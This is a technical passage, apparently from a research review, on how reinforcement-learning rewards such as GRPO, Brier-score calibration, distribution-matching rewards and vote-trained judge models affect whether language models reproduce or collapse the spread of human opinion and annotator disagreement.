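The difference in accuracy was modest. With no worked examples in the prompt, RLHF models that reasoned step by step missed the true share on these divisive items by an average of 19 to 24 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 22 to 26 for RLVR models. RLHF models that answered without reasoning did worse than the RLVR models on four of the five datasets. All of these averages are poor, since always guessing an even split would miss by at most 17 points on any of these items.

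A reading of 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart disagreed suggests one reason. On 85 percent of the items, DeepSeek-R1, the RLVR model, relied mainly on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model took people's different backgrounds into account. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on math and code encourages DeepSeek-R1's approach.

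None of these models had been trained on opinion labels, so the study measures a side effect of reasoning training and doesn't test the collapse derived above. Most of the RLVR models were smaller ones that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned to imitate R1's reasoning, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to reinforcement learning itself.

Ruiz and colleagues found a related problem with best-of-N sampling, in which a model answers a question several times and a judge model picks the best answer. They had Qwen3-32B predict ten times how annotators had split on each item. A judge model graded every step of the reasoning behind each prediction, and they kept the prediction with the highest grade. In mathematics, the same procedure raised the rate of correct answers by 14 percent on one set of problems and 18 percent on another. On the disagreement data, it did about as well as taking a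 single prediction.

| Dataset | One prediction | Best of ten, chosen by judge | Average of ten | Closest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrases | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentence inference | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The figures are distances from the annotators' actual split, so lower is better. The scales differ between datasets. The last column shows the result of always choosing the closest prediction, which requires knowing the actual split. Good predictions were therefore often among the ten, but the judge failed to select them. Averaging all ten worked better, perhaps because it flattened predictions that were too confident.

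Ruiz and colleagues found that the model's reasoning was vaguer on the disagreement tasks than in mathematics, which gave the judge less to grade. The model also wrote about ten times as much on competition problems. The researchers see this as a gap in current training, which rewards careful reasoning about mathematics but probably not about how people interpret a text. Their results do not suggest that reasoning about disagreement is impossible.

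### Models before and after post-training

A model learns from a wide range of writers during pretraining, and developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training. They used 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey, each with four options, and asked the models to answer as members of the general public or of one of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants.

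The table gives the average share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the human one.

| Model | Emulation, before | Emulation, after | Estimation, before | Estimation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 28% | 29% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27% | 43% | 22% | 19% |

Post-training made every model much worse at emulation, where the researchers counted the model's individual answers. The answers became more alike, and a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not restore the variety. But two of the three models improved at estimation, where the model stated the percentages itself. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, did best, at 14 percent. A model can evidently estimate how people's answers differ and still give nearly the same answer each time.

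Post-training also increased the differences between groups from about 70 percent of their real size to about twice their real size. The two-group example predicts this, but post-training usually combines several methods, and Grief-Albert and colleagues could not tell which one was responsible. The original models were not good simulators either. Giving each option a quarter of the answers would have been off by 27 percent, almost the same as the original models' emulation error.

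### One respondent as the key for many good answers

Conflicting answer keys also slow training. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend films, books and music. Their main dataset came from Reddit, where about five people on average reply to a request and seldom suggest the same titles. The standard method picks one of these people at random and rewards the model's list only for titles that person named. On the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. In 55 percent of comparisons, all eight of the model's lists earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

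Li and colleagues instead rewarded any title that at least one person had suggested. Across seven models and three datasets, this method matched the standard method's 2,000-step results in 25 to 53 percent as many steps. When both methods ran until neither improved, their final quality was often similar. Pooling people's answers also helped on ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions that about 100 people answered, but the standard method caught up on the test questions with longer training.

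The 60–40 question is even noisier. GRPO's squared advantages average 1. Averaging the advantages over respondents before squaring gives 0.2² = 0.04, so the choice of respondent accounts for 96 percent of the variation.

Pooling doesn't work for such a question, because rewarding any answer that somebody gave would reward both A and B, and the model would learn nothing. Using the average reward, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, would remove the noise but not the collapse. The collapse would even happen faster, because GRPO's scaling turns rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. In the group of three Yes and five No answers, each Yes would always get +1.29 instead of +0.26 on average. Recommendations avoid this difficulty because one list can satisfy many people, whereas a survey answer has to be one option.

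### The case for the majority answer

Collapsing to the majority answer can be an advantage when a task calls for a single answer. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up. If 60 percent of people consider the comment abusive, a system that copied this split would remove it with 60 percent probability and might treat two identical comments differently. Always removing it is consistent and agrees with 60 percent of people, compared with an average of 52 percent for the system that copies the split.

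Reasoning models may suit this task. When Ni and colleagues asked models for the most likely human label and sampled several answers, RLVR models identified the majority label better than RLHF models in 62.5 percent of comparisons. But the RLVR models were worse than the RLHF models at predicting how many people would disagree with the majority.

The argument is weaker when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If leaving up a threat is far more harmful than removing a joke, a moderator may want to act when only 30 percent of people see a threat, but the answer "not a threat" is the same whether that share is 30 percent or 3 percent. It also matters who disagrees. If the same 40 percent of people are outvoted on a hundred questions, a model trained on majority answers will give the answer they disagree with on all hundred.

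## Can a reward score the whole spread of opinion?

A reward can score a whole distribution of answers in two ways. To train estimation, a program grades the percentages the model states. To train emulation, a program rewards individual answers that bring the model's overall mix closer to the human one. Both approaches have brought models closer to human distributions than an exact-match reward has. Each can also conflict with part of the GRPO calculation, so developers may have to change the algorithm as well as the reward.

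### Grading stated probabilities

On the 60–40 question, suppose the model states a probability q that a respondent will answer A. The program looks up one respondent's answer and computes the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. The loss is (1 − q)² if the respondent said A and q² if the respondent said B, so the expected loss is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)².

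The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. If the true probability is 60 percent, reporting 60 percent has an expected loss of 0.24, and reporting 100 percent has an expected loss of 0.40. The absolute difference lacks this property, because reporting 60 percent would lose 0.48 on average and reporting 100 percent only 0.40.

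The program still needs only one person's answer at a time. A model can therefore learn the percentage of people who give each answer from the same answer keys that would lead it to the majority answer under an exact-match reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the exact-match reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q. The reward is

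R = m − (q − m)²,

where m is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. If an answer matches with probability p and the model honestly states q = p, the expected reward is p². On the 60–40 question, answering A with 60 percent confidence earns 0.36, and answering B with 40 percent confidence earns 0.16. The model still learns to answer A every time, but its confidence now records that 40 percent of people disagree.

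Damani and colleagues prove that this works with any bounded proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded, and it can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than an honest one. If it replaced the Brier score, answering A with 60% confidence on the 60–40 question would earn about −0.07 on average. If the question also had a third option that nobody chose, the model could pick that option with zero confidence and earn 0.

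Qwen2.5-7B, trained with RLCR on 20,000 factual questions, many with some of the relevant text removed, reached 62.1 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 percent when trained with the exact-match reward. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with the exact-match reward. On six other datasets, the gaps were 21 and 46 points. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning, so they show that a small model can learn its chance of matching an answer key, but not that it can learn how many people hold a view.

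### A problem with GRPO's scaling

The usual GRPO calculation can undo the incentive to be honest. Suppose the model gives two reports on the 60–40 question, 80 percent for A and 60 percent for A. If the respondent said A, the losses are 0.04 and 0.16, so the bolder report is better by 0.12. If the respondent said B, the losses are 0.64 and 0.36, so the bolder report is worse by 0.28.

Subtracting the group's average reward gives the 80 percent report an advantage of +0.06 in the first case and −0.14 in the second. Its average advantage is −0.02, so training favours the honest report. But dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, so the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and training favours the exaggeration. This also happens in larger groups when the reports are close together, because the division removes the difference between a small loss and a large one.

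In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. They also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, since it would pull the stated probabilities towards that model's. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. As in survey prediction, the program has to reward a probability based on a single outcome.

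The experiment compared five proper scoring rules, all of which favour the same honest forecast in theory. On 965 other questions, the average gap between forecasts and outcomes was 4.3 percentage points with the logarithmic score and 5.7 with the Brier score. The gap was 9.5 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50 percent, and 11.0 before training. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

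### Grading a full distribution

A single confidence describes the whole distribution only when a question has two options. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to lists. The model gives several different answers, each with a confidence, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If a survey question has three options and the model lists all three, one always matches the respondent, so the model would learn only from the confidences.

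Puri and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, factual questions and programming, but not on surveys. On the factual questions, the confidences in the three listed answers tended to add up to 100 percent, although those answers included the right one less than 30 percent of the time. This would not be a problem on a survey question if the list covered every option, because the true shares also add up to 100 percent.

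A reward can also compare the model's stated percentages with the recorded distribution instead of one person's answer. The target is then the same every time the question comes up, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer rewards exaggeration. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO this way on ChaosNLI, where 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. It measured the difference between the stated and human percentages with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

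| Training of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Distance from annotators | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the distribution | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with extra weight on disputed items | **0.181** | **76.8%** |

Rewarding the majority label made the model better at naming that label but worse at estimating disagreement than it was before training. Rewarding the distribution of labels improved both. On two emotion datasets, the distribution reward also brought the model's percentages closer to the annotators' than the majority-label reward did, but the distances were still large, at 0.45 to 0.55.

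The extra weight may have little to do with the small further gain. Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by a measure of disagreement that is the same for every answer to an item. In the version of GRPO they describe, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards almost completely cancels this multiplier. The multiplier makes a real difference only on unanimous items, where it is zero and the model therefore learns nothing.

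*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) grades a model's confidence about sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness by its absolute difference from the annotators' split. This is safe when the recorded split is accurate, but the paper's items have only three to six annotators each. If 15 percent of people would call a remark offensive, three annotators would all call it harmless 61 percent of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). A model would then minimise its expected absolute error by reporting that nobody would find the remark offensive. With squared error, it would do best by reporting the true 15 percent.

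### Stating percentages and sampling answers

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give an extreme example of the gap between estimating a distribution and emulating it. They told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads 0.5 percent of the time and asked for one toss. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent, though it could usually describe the distributions in such prompts correctly. Larger untrained models sampled no better.

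A researcher who needs simulated answers to a single question can use ordinary software to draw them from the stated percentages. But separate draws for each question would not give a simulated person a consistent set of views. Social scientists who want simulated people with consistent views need a model whose own answers vary as people's do.

Studies of this second approach measure the mismatch in different ways. The table shows three measures for a question on which people split 60–40.

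| Model's answers | Answers that would have to change | Sum of squared differences | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.164 |
| 80–20 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 73–27 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| 60–40 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Wu and colleagues report a distance, which is the square root of a divergence, so their figures look much larger than those in the last column.

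The most obvious reward would measure one of these differences for a whole group of answers and give every answer the same score. But GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so every advantage would be zero. Arabi and colleagues split 256 answers into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores. This did not reduce the typical error even on most of the distributions they trained on, so each answer needs its own reward.

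### Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards

Ma and colleagues base that reward on whether the model has been giving an answer too often or too rarely. Their method, Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards (DVR), has five steps.

1. Before training, the software calculates how each group answered each question. One group contains all respondents, and the others contain people who share one attribute, such as party, age or religion. Combinations of attributes would leave too few people in each group.
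2. During training, the model reads a respondent's profile and answers the question eight times. Each answer counts towards every group that the respondent belongs to.
3. The software updates a running frequency of the model's answers for each question and group, made up of 80 percent of the old frequency and 20 percent of the new one. A batch contains only 16 prompts, drawn from 174 questions, so it rarely includes two people from the same group answering the same question.
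4. The software picks one of the respondent's groups at random. It rewards each answer with the human share for that option minus the model's running share. If 52 percent of Democrats answer "a great deal" and the model's running share is 70 percent, that answer earns −0.18.
5. The software adds 1 if the answer matches the respondent's own and 0.1 if the format is right, and GRPO uses the total.

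When the options form a scale, the fourth step uses cumulative shares. If the model's answers are too low on the scale, the reward then increases for each option further up, so an answer can earn partial credit for moving in the right direction.

Ma and colleagues kept the exact-match reward because they also wanted the model to predict individuals' answers. They compared DVR with RLVR that used only the exact-match and format rewards, starting both from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. They also tried supervised distribution fitting, which adjusts the model's probabilities for the answer numbers to match a group's distribution, without any reasoning. The table also includes their baseline that ignores respondents' profiles.

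| Method | Accuracy, training questions | Divergence, training questions | Group correlation, training questions | Accuracy, new questions | Divergence, new questions | Group correlation, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring demographics | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| No training | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Supervised fitting | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
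| RLVR | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| DVR | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

The results for training questions come from respondents the model had not seen. On new questions, the baseline that ignores demographics used the real overall distribution, which a researcher would not have in practice.

DVR's divergence was 34.5 percent lower than RLVR's on the training questions and 14.6 percent lower on new ones, while accuracy hardly changed. Divergence was lower in all three pairs of training runs and in every demographic group with test data. Even so, DVR's average divergence on the training questions was about nine times that of supervised fitting.

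### How a close match can hide group differences

The baseline with no information about respondents had the lowest divergence in the table. This is possible because most groups answer most questions in similar proportions. If 65 percent of one group and 55 percent of another choose A, a model that predicts 60 percent for both has a divergence of only about 0.001 from each, even though it has removed the difference between the groups.

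The group correlation is meant to detect this. For each option, Ma and colleagues subtract the share among all respondents from the share in a group, once for the model and once for people. They then correlate the two sets of differences. A model that ignores demographics scores about zero. Supervised fitting scored 0.08, well below the untrained model's 0.22, so its low divergence came mostly from learning how people in general answer.

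On the question about guns and violence, the RLVR model's output was "a great deal" 46 percent of the time for simulated Democrats and 50 percent for simulated Republicans. The real figures were 52 and 13 percent, so the model reversed the order of the parties. The DVR model produced 51 and 25 percent. Supervised fitting had the lowest divergence on the question as a whole, but its group correlation was much lower than DVR's, at 0.17 compared with 0.47. The test covered only 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans, and the researchers chose this question as an illustration.

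The correlation measures the direction of group differences but ignores their size. A model that doubled every difference could still score 1, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found roughly that much exaggeration after post-training. Comparing the gaps directly, such as the 39 points between the parties in the survey and the 26 under DVR, would reveal this error.

### Why GRPO overshoots the target

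A simpler design compares the answers within a group directly. Suppose each answer earns

2t − c,

where t is the human share for that option and c is the share of the other answers in the group that are the same. An answer earns more if it is common among people and less if the model repeats it. The average reward is highest when the model's answer distribution equals the human one.

With groups of two, the 60–40 question gives these results.

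| Answers | Rewards | Advantages, without scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| A and B | 1.2 and 0.8 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| B and B | −0.2 and −0.2 | 0 and 0 |

When both answers in a pair are the same, the repetition penalty lowers their rewards equally, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Only mixed pairs change the model, and they always push it towards A. The model ends up answering A every time, even though matching the 60–40 split would give a higher average reward.

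*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar distortion occurs at every group size. An answer affects the group's total reward through its own reward and through the change it causes in the other rewards. Training that maximizes the total should weight both effects by 1, but GRPO weights the second by −1/(K − 1), where K is the group size. Lowering the other answers' rewards therefore increases an answer's advantage, as in a tournament where only relative performance counts.

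For a two-option question with this reward, GRPO multiplies the more popular option's lead by

2(K − 1) / (K − 2),

up to a maximum lead of 100 percentage points. A 60–40 split has a lead of 20 points, which becomes 60 points with groups of four and about 47 with groups of eight. The model therefore settles at 100–0, 80–20 and 73–27 with groups of two, four and eight. Extremely large groups would still give 70–30.

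### The Team-GRPO correction

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which scores each answer by how much it changes the group's average reward. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves a single answer, for which this average is undefined. For pairs, they instead use the total reward minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer being scored.

On the 60–40 question, a pair's total is 0.4 if both answers are A, −0.4 if both are B, and 2.0 if they differ. When the model answers A 60 percent of the time, either answer gives an average total of 1.04, so the reward does not push the model away from that split.

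With larger groups, developers could instead keep GRPO and multiply the repetition penalty by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two, because the penalty always cancels out.

The researchers tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answer distributions from many countries. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, with a single letter and no reasoning. After 200 training steps, they measured the sum of squared differences on 510 new questions. The untrained model scored 0.197.

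| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO with a doubled repetition penalty | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, ordinary GRPO collapsed. The trained model gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on about 97 percent of the test items, and it did much worse than the untrained model. With larger groups, it did slightly better than the untrained model. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation. Doing so raised the error to 0.508 with groups of two and 0.207 with groups of four.

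The middle row uses the reward that Arabi and colleagues proposed, 2t − 2c. Doubling the penalty leaves a small error that shrinks as groups grow. With a 60–40 target, the model's answers would settle at 65–35 with groups of four, but at about 60.2–39.8 with the groups of 64 that they used. In their test on GlobalOpinionQA, the prompt stated the country's percentages. Before training, about 25 percent of a small model's answers were out of place even at the best sampling temperature, beyond the mismatch that chance would cause. Training cut this to 4 percent or less.

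### Does the proof apply to running frequencies?

DVR's reward also depends on the model's other answers, but less directly. Gao and colleagues did not test DVR, so the following is an inference from the two sets of formulas.

The newest batch supplies 20 percent of a running frequency, and usually only one respondent in the batch belongs to the group concerned. The eight answers that GRPO compares therefore make up about a fifth of the frequency used to grade them. The rest comes from earlier answers, which the current ones cannot change. When the calculation is repeated with these weights, for unordered options and without the exact-match reward, a lead grows by only about 5 percent. With a 60–40 target, the answers would settle at roughly 60.5–39.5, so the tournament effect is almost negligible.

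The exact-match reward has a larger effect. Adding it with equal weight would move the balance to about 71–29, even before any division by the standard deviation.

With that division, the distribution reward can stop working altogether on a two-option question. If the respondent said A, the exact-match reward gives an answer of A one point more than an answer of B. The distribution reward can reverse this order only if the model's share of A is more than 50 percentage points away from the human share. Otherwise, A still has the higher reward, and the division produces the same advantages as the exact-match reward alone. The model would then collapse to the majority answer, as in ordinary RLVR.

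The distribution reward is more useful on questions with more options. If the respondent chose C and the model's eight answers are a mixture of A and B, the model learns nothing from the exact-match reward, while the distribution reward favours whichever of the two the model has been giving too rarely. But if all eight answers are the same, every advantage is zero, however far the model is from the human distribution. These limits may help explain why DVR reduced the divergence by only a third. Running DVR without the division would be an easy way to test this.

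### Is reinforcement learning needed?

Supervised training is more direct when a model answers with a single letter. Software can read the model's probability for each letter and adjust the parameters until the probabilities match the share of people who chose each answer. This needs no sampling and avoids GRPO's distortions. The GlobalOpinionQA experiment with Team-GRPO used single-letter answers but compared only reinforcement learning methods, so it does not show that reinforcement learning was better than supervised training.

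The supervised approach is harder when the model reasons before answering. The model can reach answer A through countless reasoning traces, and its probability of answering A is the sum over all of them. Software cannot calculate this sum, but it can sample answers and count them, which is all that reinforcement learning requires. The practical case for reinforcement learning is therefore strongest when reasoning improves the simulated answers, and there is still little evidence that it does.

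The comparison by Ma and colleagues is inconclusive because their supervised model lacked reasoning and also differed from the DVR model in its prompt, starting point and training schedule. The supervised model's target may also have weakened the differences between groups. For each training example, the software chose one of the respondent's groups at random and used that group's distribution as the target. The target for a Democrat's answer on guns might therefore be the distribution for people from the Midwest, or for married people. Averaged over many examples, party would have only a small effect on what the model learned.

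A better supervised comparison would fine-tune on each respondent's own answer, with the full profile in the prompt. As on the 60–40 question, this trains the model toward the split among people with the same profile, so it should preserve group differences. Ma and colleagues partly did this when they prepared the starting model for RLVR and DVR. They generated reasoning for 60,000 training examples and kept the 33,045 traces that led to the respondent's real answer. This selection favours answers the model already tended to give, and they do not report how well the fine-tuned model performed before reinforcement learning.

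Supervised training can also damage other abilities. Arabi and colleagues trained one version of a model with their reward and another with a supervised loss, using coin tosses and other simple distributions. The supervised version came closer to the distributions in the training set and to new ones of the same types, but reinforcement learning did slightly better on entirely new types. Supervised training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.4 to 48.2 percent, and its score on a test of following instructions from 51.2 to 28.1 percent. Reinforcement learning left both almost unchanged, though it lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points in a separate run that included opinion questions.

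The advantage of reinforcement learning is also uncertain for stated percentages. Wu and colleagues list earlier systems that predicted annotators' disagreement without GRPO. The best of these had distances of 0.197 and 0.181 on the two halves of ChaosNLI, compared with 0.173 and 0.191 for the model trained with GRPO. The systems used different underlying models, so a fair test would train the same model with and without GRPO on the same annotations.

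## How are preference votes and expert rubrics used as answer keys?

A program can't check a letter of advice or a short story against a stored answer, because two good answers may not share a single sentence. Researchers instead use a judge model to turn human opinions into rewards, in one of two ways. They ask people which of two answers is better and train the judge to predict the votes, or they ask experts what a good answer should contain and have the judge check each item.

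### Training a judge on votes

The reward model in RLHF scores each answer without giving reasons. A judge trained with RLVR reads a prompt and two answers, writes a reasoning trace, and names a winner. The human vote is the answer key. In the PRISM example, the judge would earn the reward for choosing the reply that named Cyril Ramaphosa.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen models on about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained them with GRPO on preference pairs. The resulting judge first classifies the request. If it is a problem in mathematics, code or another field that needs careful reasoning, the judge solves it and compares both answers with its own solution. For ordinary conversation, the judge writes a rubric before comparing the answers. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy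 40 percent of the weight, comprehensiveness 30, clarity 20 and helpfulness 10. The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the recorded choice, so training favours any rubric that leads to that choice, whether or not the voters had those criteria in mind.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo et al., 2025) skipped the written judgments and started from DeepSeek models that already reasoned at length. Its judge has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. For roughly 340,000 of its about 420,000 preference pairs, the answer key came from GPT-4o or from programs that checked which answer was correct, rather than from human votes.

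Both teams used a reward of +1 for a matching verdict and −1 for any other. With GRPO's usual scaling, these rewards give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0 would.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that models misjudged answers to 14 to 37 percent of the questions they could solve themselves. They therefore gave the judge a reward of 0.5 for the right verdict and 0.5 for its own solution. Creative writing tasks have no correct solution, so an existing reward model scores the judge's attempt and the two answers being judged. The judge gets the second 0.5 if its attempt scores closer to the preferred answer than to the rejected one.

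### How well the judges predict votes

The largest RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 percent for the best earlier reward model. It led only on RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 to the earlier model's 70.9 and did especially well on mathematics. It was slightly behind on the other two.

Guo and colleagues tested the value of reasoning more directly by training a second judge on the same data to name a winner without reasoning first. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter versions of the two judges on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is verifiably better, and on PandaLM, where people compared answers for qualities such as clarity and formality.

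| Test | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| PandaLM | 76.7% | 78.8% |

Reasoning helped the judge most on problems where it could look for an error. It made the judge worse at comparing chat replies, but this did not happen with a smaller pair of judges.

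Sun and colleagues compared several 7-billion-parameter judges on two further tests. PPE Correctness pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and PPE Preference uses human votes. Random guessing would score 50 percent on either.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| RM-R1, trained from that model | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| S2J, trained from that model | 65.5% | 64.3% |
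| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before training | 61.0% | 59.8% |
| RM-R1, trained from that model | 64.7% | 53.5% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, trained from that model | 64.6% | 58.8% |

Every judge became better at identifying the correct answer. The two that started from DeepSeek's reasoning model did not improve at predicting votes, and one got clearly worse. A judge can therefore have a high benchmark average and still perform poorly on matters of taste.

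A score of 65 percent may be close to the highest accuracy possible if voters are often divided. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, 63 percent of annotators sided with the majority in one human preference dataset, 74 percent in another and 84 percent in a third. These figures are only a rough guide to the highest possible accuracy, because small panels produce majorities by chance. If four people voted by tossing coins, the majority side would have 69 percent of the votes on average.

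### From the vote to another model

Developers want judges mainly to train other models. Human votes are the answer key for the judge, and the judge's verdicts then become the reward for a second model, which is not trained on the votes directly.

Guo and colleagues carried out both stages. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote eight answers to each question. The trained judge compared each answer with four randomly chosen others and picked the better one each time. The Elo system, used to rate chess players, turned these wins and losses into ratings, which GRPO used as rewards. The model's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning rose steadily, even though this stage needed no answer keys.

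In another experiment, the judge chose the better answer in 80,000 pairs, and Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these choices with direct preference optimization. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 18.3 to 55.4. Training on GPT-4o's choices instead raised it to 51.9, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, so neither experiment tested whether people preferred the trained model's replies.

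A minority preference can be lost when a judge is trained on split votes, and again when that judge is used to train a second model. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer brief replies to a certain kind of request and 40 percent prefer detailed ones. An exact-match reward teaches the judge to choose the brief reply every time. GRPO then uses the judge's choices to train the second model to be brief.

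Even if a judge picked the brief reply in only 60 percent of matches, brief replies would still have higher ratings on average, and a model that maximizes its rating would still learn to be brief. Preserving the split requires changing both the first and second stages.

### What happens to split votes

Many datasets lose the disagreement among annotators before the judge's training begins. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that developers usually reduce a split vote to a single majority label. The subjective part of S2J's training data came from HelpSteer3, whose labels reflect consistent judgments by several annotators. This makes the labels more reliable, but it means the judge trains on few comparisons that divide people.

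The simplest alternative is a soft label, which stores the share of annotators who preferred A. An ordinary RLHF reward model can use it directly. The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula converts a 60 percent share into a lead for A of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, and a 90 percent share into a lead of about 2.2 points.

The drawback is that the reward model gives the same small lead whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. People may split 60–40 between two nearly identical jokes because they hardly care which they choose, or between a tame joke and an insulting one because many people strongly like or dislike the insult.

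Fang and colleagues therefore give each answer a mean score r and a spread s. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Votes alone can't determine these numbers. A lead of 0.36 with a spread of 1 for each answer gives a 60 percent preference, and so does a lead of 3.6 with a spread of 10.

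To set the scale, Fang and colleagues add two labels per answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If an answer has an 84 percent chance of clearing the low bar and a 50 percent chance of clearing the high one, its spread equals the distance between the bars. If the chances are 60 and 40 percent, the spread is about twice that distance, indicating a more divisive answer. Fang and colleagues report better results than with standard reward models on four datasets. However, their extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the estimated spread partly reflects how those models rate answers.

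### Rewards that match the share of voters

Halpern and colleagues keep the disagreement by training several reward models, each with its own consistent preferences. Their aim is pairwise calibration: for any two answers, the share of reward models that prefer A should equal the share of annotators who prefer A. If k reward models have weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1, the predicted share is

p̂ = Σ α_j × [1 if reward model j scores A above B, otherwise 0].

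The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over many pairs, where p is the human share.

If 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, a single reward model still has to rank one of them first. Its predicted share of people who prefer A is therefore 1 or 0, and its squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. Five equally weighted reward models, three ranking A first and two ranking B first, would have no error on this pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a set with no error on all pairs at once is computationally intractable in general, but that a small set can come close.

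In practice, they add one reward model at a time and train each new one on the error left by the earlier ones. They tested this with up to eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B. On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always puts one answer first. One of the datasets used model-generated scores instead of human votes.

The comparison is a little unfair to single reward models. One trained on soft labels can give a perfectly calibrated prediction that 60 percent of people prefer A, but a policy trained to maximize its score loses the minority view. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy for each reward model, although in their experiments they only used each reward model to select from 100 sampled replies. With separate policies, a service could show users several replies, let them choose a policy that suits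 them, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight.

The reward models do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on two comparisons. The same people may have voted together both times, or the two splits may be unrelated, and vote shares that don't identify the annotators are the same in either case. A user who chose a policy for its view on one subject might therefore get a view on another subject that is rare among people who share the first view.

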